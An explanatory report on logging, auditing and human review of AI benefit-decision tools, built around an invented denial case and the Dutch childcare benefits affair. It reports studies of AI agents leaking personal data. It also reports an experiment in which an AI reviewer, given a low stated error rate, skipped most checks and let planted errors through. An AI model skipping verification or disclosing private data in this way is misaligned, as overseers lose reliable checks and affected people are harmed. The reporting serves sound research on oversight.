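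Two logging standards are being drafted. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the European draft prEN 18229-1, which builds on it. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Leon Smith (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final-draft stage and the European one had just gone out for comment. They are listed for publication in May and June 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

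In the international draft, a log entry consists of a time, a source, a type of event, the data and a level of severity. The draft also requires developers to explain how they chose the events to log and what happens when the log runs out of space. Under the European draft, an expected change that does not occur counts as an event. Marta's application vanished in a merge, and a log that records only what happened to the remaining applications would contain nothing about her.

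The European draft also defines traceability narrowly. The logs must let a regulator or provider verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If that version came with the weekly default, Marta's denial would pass this test. The draft is stricter than the Act's six months on retention where harm is irreversible, because logs must then last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

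### One case, field by field

A log for Marta's case should let a stranger find the wrong figure without asking anyone who worked on the case. Both the case and the log entries below are invented. A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | Entry in Marta's case |
|---|---|
| Case and run | Case number, run number, date and time with time zone |
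| Input version | Fingerprint of the pay-slip image; wage-register copy of 3 March |
| Lineage of income | Slip image → "1,600", no pay period found → default "weekly" → 1,600 × 52 ÷ 12 = 6,933 |
| Lineage of identity | Applied as Ruiz Delgado; clerk changed to Ruiz; matched to a register entry by surname and birth date |
| Lineage of household | 3 people; duplicate rule removed 1; 2 people |
| Model and prompt version | Scoring model 4.2, denial threshold 0.80; exact language-model version, full prompt and settings |
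| Checks and results | "Birth date present": passed. "Pay period present": not run. "Slip agrees with register": not run |
| Output | Score 0.93; recommendation to deny; full text of the explanation |
| What the reviewer saw | Summary screen; pay slip not opened |
| What the reviewer changed | Nothing |
| Reviewer's reason | "Income over limit", chosen from a menu |
| Time spent | 48 seconds |

The income row alone would let her agency find the fault. The agency could also search the log for "no pay period found" to identify everyone else the default affected. Michigan needed two years to re-examine its fraud findings. A searchable lineage field could have produced the list of averaged cases on the first day, though staff would still have had to obtain real weekly wages.

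"Not run" needs its own entry because a blank could mean that a check passed, failed or never existed. The language model wrote that the wage register confirmed Marta's income, but the row on checks contradicts this. If a tool lets a language model write its own database queries, the log should also record the queries that ran.

Case records also need a batch record that counts the applications going in and coming out, because the merge dropped Marta's first application before it had a score or reviewer to record. Opening a record when each application arrived would have shown whose were missing. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends identifiers for datasets and runs, which would also let an engineer trace a model back to its training data.

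*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and error messages is not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It proposes also recording the points of human oversight, corrections and who owned the final decision. The paper uses a court case about Air Canada and an invented hiring process as examples, so it shows what such a log could contain but not whether keeping one leads to better decisions.

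The fields about the reviewer are also the hardest to interpret. A forty-eight-second review with the slip closed is strong evidence that nobody checked the income. A ten-minute review is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because the caseworker may have been on the phone. The agency should also store the screen as the caseworker saw it, since a later redesign could give prominence to a warning that was easy to miss at the bottom of the original screen.

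### Running an old case again

Replay means rerunning a past case from its record. An engineer loads the stored pay slip and register copy, restores the program, models and settings used that day, runs the case and compares the result with the log. If the new result differs, the record is incomplete or something in the system has changed.

An exact replay of Marta's case would only give $6,933 again, so replay is more useful when the engineer changes one value. With the pay period set to "monthly", her income falls to $1,600, and the new score shows how much the denial depended on the default pay period. The agency can then run the corrected software on all earlier cases and send those whose result changes to a caseworker.

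Fixed rules can be replayed reliably, because 1,600 × 52 ÷ 12 gives the same answer in any year. So can a scoring model if the agency has kept its own copy. Language models are harder to replay, partly because many agencies would rent one from a company that can retire it or update it under the same name. Its output may also be partly random, and small numerical differences between computers can change the text even when the settings are meant to keep it the same. If a replay two years later produced an explanation that no longer mentioned the wage register, the agency could not tell whether the old log was false or the model had changed.

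The log therefore has to contain the complete text the caseworker read as well as the prompt, so that nobody needs the old model to recover it. If a model's developer allows downloads, the agency can keep a copy of the model. Otherwise, its contract could require notice before a version is withdrawn, giving staff time to rerun a set of test cases on the old and new versions. The agency also needs to save the outside data the tool used. If an entry in the wage register has since been corrected, a replay that queries the register live will test a different case.

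### Making changes to the log visible

A complete log is of little use in a dispute if the agency could have rewritten it after the complaint. Article 12 does not mention tampering, but the international draft standard includes checking that log data is accurate, complete and unaltered. A hash chain is a common way to check for alterations.

A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same fingerprint. In a chain, each new fingerprint covers the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

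h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

Here record_i is the i-th record, h_i is its fingerprint, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so a change to an early record alters every later fingerprint.

A toy function shows this with numbers small enough to check by hand. The fingerprint starts at 0. For each record, the function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose that after Marta appeals, someone changes her caseworker's 48 seconds to 480.

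| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool computes an income of 6,933 | 951 | 951 |
| 2. Caseworker confirms after 48 seconds (changed to 480) | 616 | 51 |
| 3. Agency sends the letter on day 14 | 167 | 598 |

If the person edits only the record, the stored 616 no longer fits it. A more careful person would recalculate the second and third fingerprints too, and the altered chain would then look consistent. To prevent this, the agency has to give the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. An auditor who received 167 in March will notice when the chain ends in 598. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since 1,045 seconds would give the same fingerprint as 48. Real hash functions produce numbers with dozens of digits and have no such easy shortcut.)

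The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. The tool wrote an income of 6,933 into the first record, and the chain protects that wrong number. It would also protect a false tick if a caseworker marked "pay slip checked" without opening the slip. The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged either, or a record that someone rewrote before the next fingerprint went to the auditor. To find a false entry, someone has to compare the log with outside evidence, such as the pay slip or information from Marta's employer.

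### Full logs and little personal data

A log detailed enough to replay Marta's case holds her wages, her address and her children's birth dates. It also points to the other Marta Ruiz, who never applied. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. But it also requires them to be able to demonstrate that they comply, which is difficult without records. Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, leaves the GDPR in force.

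Better design removes some of the conflict. The agency needs to know which register entry it matched to Marta, but it can record the entry's reference number without copying details of the other woman's cars into the file. It can store the pay slip once, under tight access limits, and put only the slip's fingerprint in the log.

Deletion is more awkward, because removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep personal data outside the chain and put only fingerprints of that data in it. A plain fingerprint of a birth date gives little protection, because a century has only about 36,525 days and a computer can fingerprint them all almost instantly to find the match. The agency should add a long random number to the data before computing the fingerprint, and store that number with the data. When it deletes both, the chain still verifies, but nobody can recover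 the birth date from what is left. The entry may still count as personal data if a case number or another file links it to the person.

The agency has to set a limit on how long it keeps the slip, because the tool's design cannot determine one. Once the slip is deleted, the log still shows "1,600, no pay period found", but nobody can check whether the wage was monthly. A sensible limit is the time Marta has to appeal or the time the agency has to reclaim money, whichever is longer. If the agency can demand repayment years later, it should still have the evidence the household would need to contest the debt. Keeping everything indefinitely in case it proves useful would be hard to defend under the GDPR.

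The log also holds personal data about the caseworker. If managers use the time field to set quotas, staff will learn to leave the slip open while they do something else, and the agency will lose one of its few ways to tell whether anyone read it.

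## How misuse of data is caught or prevented

A log can contain every step that led to Marta's denial without showing whether the agency was allowed to use the data in those steps. Whether it was allowed depends on the purpose, the kind of data, who looked at it and where it went afterwards. Each needs its own check, and all the checks can run before a decision takes effect.

| Misuse | Example in Marta's agency | Check before the decision |
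|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purpose | An analyst feeds medical notes into the score | The database tests a purpose label on every query |
| Forbidden attribute, or a stand-in for it | The score uses country of birth, or the language of the application form | Staff compare the model's inputs with a list of forbidden ones and test the rest for stand-ins |
| Access without a reason | A caseworker opens a former partner's file | A program matches each lookup to a task |
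| Disclosure by the tool | An email to an employer mentions a medical note | A filter inspects outgoing text |

### A purpose label on every query

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, organizations may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways that conflict with those purposes. Marta's agency is American, so the GDPR does not bind it, but it could enforce its own rules similarly by listing the permitted purposes for every field in its database and having the database reject any query that does not state one of them.

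Suppose the analyst who wants a better score requests three fields for all 10,000 applicants and enters "eligibility score" as the purpose.

| Field requested | Permitted purposes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Eligibility score, appeal, repayment | Allowed |
| Household size | Eligibility score, appeal, repayment | Allowed |
| Medical note | Exemption from the work requirement | Refused |

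If an analyst's query includes medical notes that the agency's list doesn't allow, the database rejects the whole query, even if the notes would improve the score. It also logs the attempt and identifies the field that caused the rejection. The analyst can remove the notes or ask the agency's privacy officer to change the list, which requires a written justification.

The analyst could get around this by entering "exemption from the work requirement" instead. To prevent that, the database can compare the query with the current workload. If only 140 applicants asked for an exemption that month, processing their requests doesn't require 10,000 medical notes. Copies are harder to control. Once a colleague has lawfully exported the notes to a spreadsheet, queries no longer go through the database, so the purpose label has to be copied with the data as part of its lineage. Any field derived from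 the notes, such as "unfit for work: yes", needs the label too.

The check is also useless if the purposes are vague. If a database accepted "fighting fraud" as a purpose, almost any query would pass. From 2013 to 2020 the Dutch tax administration kept a blacklist called FSV, with reports of proven and suspected fraud about more than 270,000 people. Staff used it to assess tax returns and benefit applications, build risk models and record requests from other public bodies. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax administration, €3.7 million over the list, including €750,000 for failing to define the list's purposes precisely in advance.

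### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare through a benefits office in the tax administration. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. In 2019 the press and parliament took up the cases of parents the office had wrongly treated as fraudsters. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

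The Dutch benefits office had a lawful reason to check nationality, because foreigners, unlike Dutch citizens, can claim childcare benefit only if they live in the country legally. But the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the office also used nationality in three unlawful ways. It described them in a 2020 investigation report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, and set the fines in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

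| What the office did | When | Why it was unlawful | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens | January 2014 to June 2020 | Dutch nationality alone already settles the question of eligibility | €750,000 |
| Used "Dutch or not Dutch" as an input to a risk model | At least March 2016 to October 2018 | A less intrusive input was available; discriminatory | €1 million |
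| Used nationality to search for organized fraud | 2013 to February 2019 | The searches gave no evidence that nationality was relevant; discriminatory | €1 million |

The legal test was necessity, which allows a public body to use personal data for its task only if the intrusion is proportionate to the aim and no less intrusive way of achieving it is reasonably available.

The risk model failed this test. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and scored each new one from 0 to 1 on several dozen indicators. Each month staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, which could delay payment. Being foreign could raise an application's score, but was not enough by itself to make it high. A Polish parent registered with a Dutch municipality is as eligible as a Dutch parent, yet the model treated the Polish parent as a higher risk. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens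 pointed out that the office could have used an indicator of legal residence instead, which is more relevant to whether someone qualifies.

Staff made broader use of nationality in fraud searches. In July 2013 an employee ordered a monthly count of all applicants by nationality, without any specific suspicion. In 2014, two searches for everyone of a single nationality who had applied for childcare benefit in a certain period returned 6,074 Ghanaian and 363 Bulgarian applicants. Between May 2018 and February 2019, staff ran 213 queries after reports of possible fraud and requested nationality in all of them.

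Simple checks would have exposed all three uses. The model's scorecard, which lists its inputs and their points, had a row named "av_nationaliteit", so comparing the inputs with a list of forbidden ones would have found it. The order form for the monthly count listed nationality as something to test for, and a purpose check could have blocked the query. That check would also have found no permitted purpose for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which is a reason to delete them. Reviewing the access logs for unusual lookups would probably have missed all three uses, because staff were doing their assigned work.

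These checks would have helped only if someone outside the fraud team had written the list of permitted uses, and if the office had acted on the results. The authority's predecessor had advised the government in 2012 to stop processing second nationalities unnecessarily. When the authority asked about the practice in July 2017, the head of the tax administration replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The benefits director corrected this only in April 2019, the same month that inspectors visited the office, looked at the system themselves and demanded documents. An outside reviewer should therefore read a model's list of inputs instead of asking managers what it contains.

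An employee of the office had also deleted the monthly queries and their results, citing the GDPR. Only one result was found, in another employee's own files, so Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish whether the count had run every month. A separate log of the queries would have shown whether it had.

The tax administration still has problems of this kind. *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a letter from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens based on interviews with 32 people, noted clear improvements in how the administration organizes privacy work. It also found that responsibilities were unclear and that the administration had no central overview of what it still had to do to comply with the GDPR.

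### Why correct results do not show lawful use

The benefits office removed nationality from its risk model in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. While it did help, an accuracy test would have supported keeping it, because such a test checks whether the tool's output matches the facts, not whether the office may lawfully use the data. Even if all 100 applications selected in a month had contained errors, a Dutch parent with the same errors might have avoided the check only because they were Dutch.

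Some of the model's apparent accuracy can also come from uneven checking. The office had added the indicator because of what its inspectors found in earlier work. If inspectors check foreigners more closely, they will find more of the errors foreigners make, and those cases become training examples. A model trained on them will appear to confirm that foreigners are a higher risk, even if Dutch applicants make just as many errors and nobody has looked for them.

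### Finding stand-ins

Deleting the nationality column does not prevent misuse if other data reveal the same information. A list of forbidden inputs would not catch two of the signs of fraud risk listed in documents at the Dutch tax administration: gifts to mosques, and high deductions for medicine by taxpayers whose surnames ended in "-ić", an ending common in the former Yugoslavia.

The agency can test whether an input is a stand-in for the forbidden attribute by measuring how well it predicts that attribute. Suppose Marta's agency asks 1,000 randomly chosen applicants where they were born, and 200 say abroad. Guessing "born here" for every applicant would be right 800 times. The agency then looks at the language of the application form.

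| Form language | Born abroad | Born here | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| English | 50 | 770 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Someone who guessed "abroad" for every Spanish form and "born here" for every English one would be right 920 times. Form language is therefore a strong proxy for birthplace, and it has no bearing on whether a household qualifies, so the agency should remove it from the score. Income might predict birthplace too, but the agency needs it to assess eligibility. The test can only identify inputs that need a justification, and a person has to decide whether the justification is good enough.

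Besides testing each input separately, the agency should train a simple model to predict birthplace from all the inputs at once, because district, type of job and household size might together reveal it even if none of them does alone. The agency should also take households that a careful manual check has found eligible and compare the tool's recommendations by the applicant's birthplace. If the tool recommends denial for 12 percent of those with an applicant born abroad and 3 percent of the others, something is wrong even if no single input looks suspicious.

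The Dutch cases show that officials do use stand-ins, but they don't show how many of them a test like this would find.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

All of these tests require the agency to know where people were born, which it may have avoided collecting so that nobody could misuse it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The conflict is strongest for what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health, which organizations may use only if a specific exception applies.

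The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI added such an exception in 2026. Under the new Article 4a of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, the first condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Orrick lists further safeguards, including replacing names with codes, controlling access, limiting onward sharing and deleting the data promptly. The rule also covers other AI systems and models, unlike an earlier version that covered only providers of high-risk systems. While the law was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers to keep the exception narrow and clearly defined, according to the National Law Review.

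To work within these limits, an agency could give a small separate team the ethnic origin of a random sample of applicants, with case codes instead of names. The team would run the tests, pass on only the rates for each group and then delete the data, so the people who build the score would never see any applicant's origin.

The exception permits testing but, as Orrick notes, does not require it. Article 10 will separately require providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias once those duties begin. A benefits agency that is allowed to test may still lack the data, since applicants may not want to disclose their ethnic origin. The Dutch benefits office did not have this problem with nationality, because it already held that information to check eligibility and nationality is not a special category of data. It could have compared how often its model selected eligible Dutch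 and foreign parents, provided it also had a lawful basis for using the data that way.

### Lookups without a reason

A caseworker who opens a former partner's file may be authorized to use the database, and the query may carry a valid purpose label. The sign of misuse is that the caseworker has no task connected with that file. Hospitals have long kept records of such lookups. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* describes these logs, which list who accessed which patient's record, when, and what they did.

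Before Marta's letter goes out, a program could compare everyone who opened her file with those who had worked on her case, answered her calls or supervised someone who did. It would send any lookup without a match to a reviewer outside the team. The program could also look for connections between employees and the people whose files they open, such as a shared address or surname, or for unusual activity, such as a caseworker opening forty files on a day with ten assigned cases.

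More elaborate systems learn what is normal for each role and flag departures from it. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* tested several learning methods on simulated hospital logs. For spotting unusual access, the most precise method was right in 65.5 percent of its warnings, while a different method had the highest detection rate, at 97.7 percent. Some other set-ups gave almost no false alarms, possibly because simulated misuse is easier to recognize than real misuse. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that tests on real audit logs are rare, so these percentages don't show how well the methods would perform in a working hospital.

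Results in practice are likely to be worse because misuse is rare. Suppose staff at Marta's agency open files 50,000 times a month and 20 of these lookups are improper. A check that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the proper lookups will produce about 518 warnings, of which 500 are false. The agency could first review warnings that have a second sign of misuse, such as a shared address, but it would then catch some improper lookups late or not at all.

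Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the minister €500,000 for poor access control, logging and log review on the FSV blacklist. It had found similar failings in another department of the tax administration in 2018. Unauthorized staff could view the list. Employees also regularly exported parts of it so that colleagues without access could search them, and the administration did not know what happened to the copies. Exports therefore need a separate control, with a named approver and an expiry date. The administration's own assessment concluded in January 2019 that the list broke the GDPR, but the list stayed in use for another 13 months.

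### What language-model agents disclose

An AI decision tool may also leak personal data, especially if it includes an agent, meaning a language model that can act through other programs. Suppose the agent emails Marta's employer to ask how often she is paid. The employer needs only her name and the dates on her pay slip, but the agent can read her whole file and might mention her children or a medical note.

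A filter can inspect the email before the tool sends it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term action control for checks at the moment an agent acts, as opposed to checks on which data it may read. Simple filters look for patterns such as birth dates and identity numbers, so they will miss a sentence like "she has been unable to work since her operation". A filter can also repeat an earlier error. The tool matched Marta to the wrong Marta Ruiz, so a letter mentioning two cars would have disclosed another woman's property. A filter relying on the same match would have treated the cars as Marta's.

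Developers therefore also need to test how the agent behaves when it has more information than it should pass on. Many such tests draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the setting. For example, a medical note may go to the official who decides on an exemption but not to an employer. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), each scenario in the PrivacyLens test specifies the data's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the conditions under which the data may be passed on. The model then carries out a user's request, and the test records whether the model withheld the sensitive information.

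*Capable but Careless* (2026) gave 15 agents that operate ordinary computer applications tasks in an artificial workspace of six applications containing personal data, and measured what they disclosed in the end. Twelve of the 15 leaked data in more than half of the scenarios. Several of the agents that were best at completing tasks were among those that leaked most, so choosing the most capable agent does not protect the data. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios harder than everyday tasks, so the results are better for comparing agents than for estimating how often one would leak in an office. A smaller test, in which two agents worked through the actual screens in 50 scenarios, showed the same pattern.

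It is safer to give the agent less data in the first place. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measured how much personal information could be removed from a prompt before the answer got worse. Much of it could go, particularly with larger and more capable models. But current models were poor at predicting how little they needed, so an agency should not leave that choice to the agent. For the email to Marta's employer, staff can decide in advance to give the agent only her name, the employer's name and the dates on the slip. Where tasks vary too much for a fixed list, a second program could edit the agent's requests. *ToolMinimize* (2026) proposes auditing and rewriting such requests to expose less personal data.

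A model that passes a disclosure test may fail it after an update. *Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can damage a model's handling of private information even when the examples are harmless. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its letters to make the style friendlier should therefore repeat the disclosure tests before using the new version.

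## What theory says about layers of checks

Every check takes staff time, so an agency has to decide how many to run and how long to spend on each. How much another check helps depends on which errors the earlier ones missed. Simple arithmetic can show this, but the result is only as accurate as the numbers used.

### Two checks in a row

Suppose Marta's agency repairs its pay-slip reader, and wrong results fall from 500 to 200 in 10,000. The remaining errors are harder to spot, so the automatic check now catches only 60 percent of them. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of correct cases.

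| | Result is wrong | Result is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Staff go through the 610 flagged cases and, in this example, correct all 120 real errors. A reviewer then reads the 9,390 unflagged cases, which contain another 80 errors. If the reviewer catches half of them, 40 remain. If the reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the check and catches only a fifth, 64 remain.

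Suppose half of the 200 errors are easy to find and half are hard, and the check misses 10 of the easy ones and 70 of the hard ones. Each of the two reviewers below would miss 100 of the 200 errors when working alone, so an ordinary test might not tell them apart.

| Reviewer | Misses among easy errors | Misses among hard errors | Errors that escape both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both kinds | 50% | 50% | 40 |
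| Same weakness as the check | 10% | 90% | 64 |
| Opposite weakness | 90% | 10% | 16 |

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula, which they worked out for software that marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays:

P(both miss) = P(check misses) × P(reviewer misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the check also tend to be hard for the reviewer. In this example, the product of the miss rates is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 40 of the 200 errors. The covariance is 0.12 for the reviewer with the same weakness as the check, so 64 errors escape both, and −0.12 for the reviewer with the opposite weakness, so 16 do. An agency that tests its check and its reviewer separately will measure catch rates of 60 and 50 percent, multiply the miss rates and expect 40 errors to escape,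 whichever reviewer it hires. To learn the covariance, it has to give both the same errors and count how many both miss, as researchers have done with pairs of AI reviewers.

Nuclear engineers have a standard correction for linked mistakes. If a person would fail at a task with probability *p*, and has just failed at a related one, they raise *p* to *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*. A 1983 handbook sets *a* at 5 percent for low dependence, about 14 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. With these values, between 42 and 60 of the agency's 80 remaining errors would escape. But an agency can't look up a reliable value of *a* for its own reviewers. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook's values never had a documented basis. Their own estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from 20 to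 100 percent across eight pairs of actions, and each estimate rested on only one or two double failures.

Improving the automatic check may also help less than expected. In an invented example by Strigini and colleagues, nine out of ten cancers are easy to see, and reader and software together miss 18.9 percent of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their original number lowers that figure only to 18.7 percent, because readers detect those cancers almost as well without the software. The same improvement on the rare, hard cancers lowers it to 17.1 percent.

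### False alarms when errors are rare

The agency's flags are an efficient way to find errors, even though about 80 percent of them are false. At five minutes a case, staff need about 51 hours to check the 610 flags, or 25 minutes for each error they correct. Reading the unflagged cases takes 783 hours, which is almost 20 hours per error for the reviewer who finds 40 errors and 49 hours for the one who finds 16.

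If the agency improves its software further and only 20 results in 10,000 are wrong, the same check will raise 499 false alarms and find 12 errors. Only one flag in 43 will then mark a real error, although the check is as good as before, and staff will be even more likely to stop reading the flags.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates the error rate among unreviewed cases by multiplying the overall error rate by the share of errors missed, then dividing by the share of cases left unreviewed. Before anyone reads the unflagged cases, the rate is 0.02 × 0.4 ÷ 0.939, or 0.85 percent. Whether errors that rare are worth looking for depends on how long they take to find and how much harm they do.

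### How long a check is worth

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a case contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error. With k = 5, a reviewer finds 63 percent of errors in five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen, so each extra minute adds less. The formula comes from a 1946 US Navy report on search.

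An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs someone c minutes later, so finding it saves c − R. If a share q of cases is wrong, a reviewer who has just opened a case saves q(c − R)/k minutes for each minute spent checking. Checking pays only if this is more than 1, which means that q must exceed the break-even rate:

break-even rate = k/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, while an error that escapes the check wastes 600 minutes (ten hours). The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If the share of wrong results, q, is higher than that, the best checking time is k × ln(q ÷ break-even rate).

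| Share of results that are wrong | Best checking time per case | Errors in 10,000 cases | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 2,000 | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 1,000 | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 200 | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 50 | 50 |

Above the break-even rate, a better AI model saves time but does not reduce the number of escaped errors. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile, and the number of errors left at that point depends on k, c and R, not on the initial number. With fewer errors at the start, the reviewer reaches that point sooner and catches a smaller share of them. Making errors easier to find reduces escapes. If the agency shows the pay slip next to the extracted income and this halves k, the break-even rate also halves, and 42 errors escape instead of 85. When 2 percent of results are wrong, the best checking time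 also falls slightly, to 3.9 minutes.

By coincidence, the agency's unflagged cases are almost exactly at Lijo's break-even rate. With these values, reading them would waste time, since it takes nearly 20 hours to find an error whose harm is valued at ten. But ten hours may be far too little for a wrong denial that leaves a family without food money for months and ends in a hearing. If c is 100 hours, the break-even rate falls to 0.08 percent and the reviewer should spend almost 12 minutes on every unflagged case. The model does not determine c, and an agency that counts only its own staff time will set it too low.

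A caseworker may have less reason to check. If a missed error takes up only 20 minutes of this person's time, checking is worthwhile for them only when more than half of the results are wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes this conflict between a worker's interests and an institution's. It shows that a better AI model can lower the quality of the work because some workers rationally stop checking its output. A small difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker checks. More training on automation bias would not fix this, because these workers are not biased.

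### How many clean audits are enough

An agency that wants to stop checking has to show that the error rate is below break-even. It can have someone thoroughly audit a random sample of cases. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − q)^n. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.85 percent, this chance must be no more than 5 percent at q = 0.85 percent, which takes 352 audited cases with no errors. The number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

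A small sample of checks cannot rule out a low error rate. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a test of AI code review, a second AI model rechecked 40 judgments and agreed with all of them. That only shows the rate of disagreement is below about 7 percent, while the study needed to rule out error rates of around 0.5 percent. The two models could also have made the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than 40 careful human checks would have been.

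The 352-case audit is also hard to pass. A tool that is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases has only a 17 percent chance of passing without an error. If the auditors find one error, the agency needs about 560 cases in total for the same assurance. The result applies only to the kind of case in the sample. An agency that audited 352 weekly pay slips would learn nothing about how the tool handles people who are paid monthly, like Marta.

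### When the model of checking fails

Lijo needs five assumptions for the number of escaped errors to stay at 85: each case contains at most one error that matters; the chance of finding it follows the formula above; repairs work; the reviewer knows the true error rate and minimizes total time, including the time others lose to escaped errors; and the reviewer decides in advance how long to check and keeps reading after finding an error.

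Some departures do little harm. For example, if the reviewer stops at the first error found, the escape rate is 0.84 percent when 2 percent of results are wrong and 0.60 percent when 30 percent are, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is more accurate.

Blind spots change the result more, because the formula assumes that a reviewer will eventually find every error. Suppose the reviewer cannot see one error in five, perhaps because the evidence isn't in the file. With 10 percent of results wrong, 200 invisible errors escape along with the 85 visible ones. With 2 percent wrong, only 40 invisible errors escape. In this case a better AI model does reduce escaped errors, and longer checking cannot make up for a worse one.

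The reviewer may also trust the tool too much. If 10 percent of results are wrong but the reviewer believes only 1 percent are, the best checking time seems to be under a minute instead of 12 minutes. The reviewer then misses about 850 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 85. Lijo calculates that overestimating a tool's reliability tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per case, counting the extra errors, while underestimating it tenfold loses 7. An agency that is unsure how reliable its tool is should therefore use a low estimate.

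Lijo's k is also fixed, although people can lose a skill they don't use. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization that cuts back on practice as its automatic checker improves. In their numerical example, a better checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works. When it first breaks down, the staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent in an organization with a weaker checker. The percentages depend on the values Gan and Gan chose, but the possible loss of skill is a reason to test reviewers occasionally without the tool.

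### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo also tested whether misplaced trust reduces checking, with the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The model checked one-page briefs, each with nine figures, drawn from three companies' financial filings that were published after its training data was collected. Lijo planted a single wrong figure in some briefs, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs contained an error.

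In one set of 40 briefs, 12 contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate of 30 percent, no wrong figure got through. With a stated rate of 3 percent for the same briefs, the reviewer checked on average 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and missed the wrong figure in 9 briefs, or 22.5 percent of them. Based on the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

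Skipping the check is the right decision if only 3 percent of briefs are wrong, so the reviewer was not careless. It also corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it. Lijo then told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing. Anyone who sets up an AI reviewer should therefore give it an error rate from a real audit or none.

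The experiment supports Lijo's prediction about trust but not the prediction that effort changes gradually. When Lijo varied the error rate and told the reviewer the true rate each time, the reviewer checked either nothing or all nine figures in 96 percent of cases. The experiment also couldn't test whether escaped errors stay constant, because checking all nine figures caught every planted error. The reviewer was a single model with the costs written into its instructions, so the results may not apply to caseworkers, who have to judge the costs themselves.

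### A simulation of food-benefit checks

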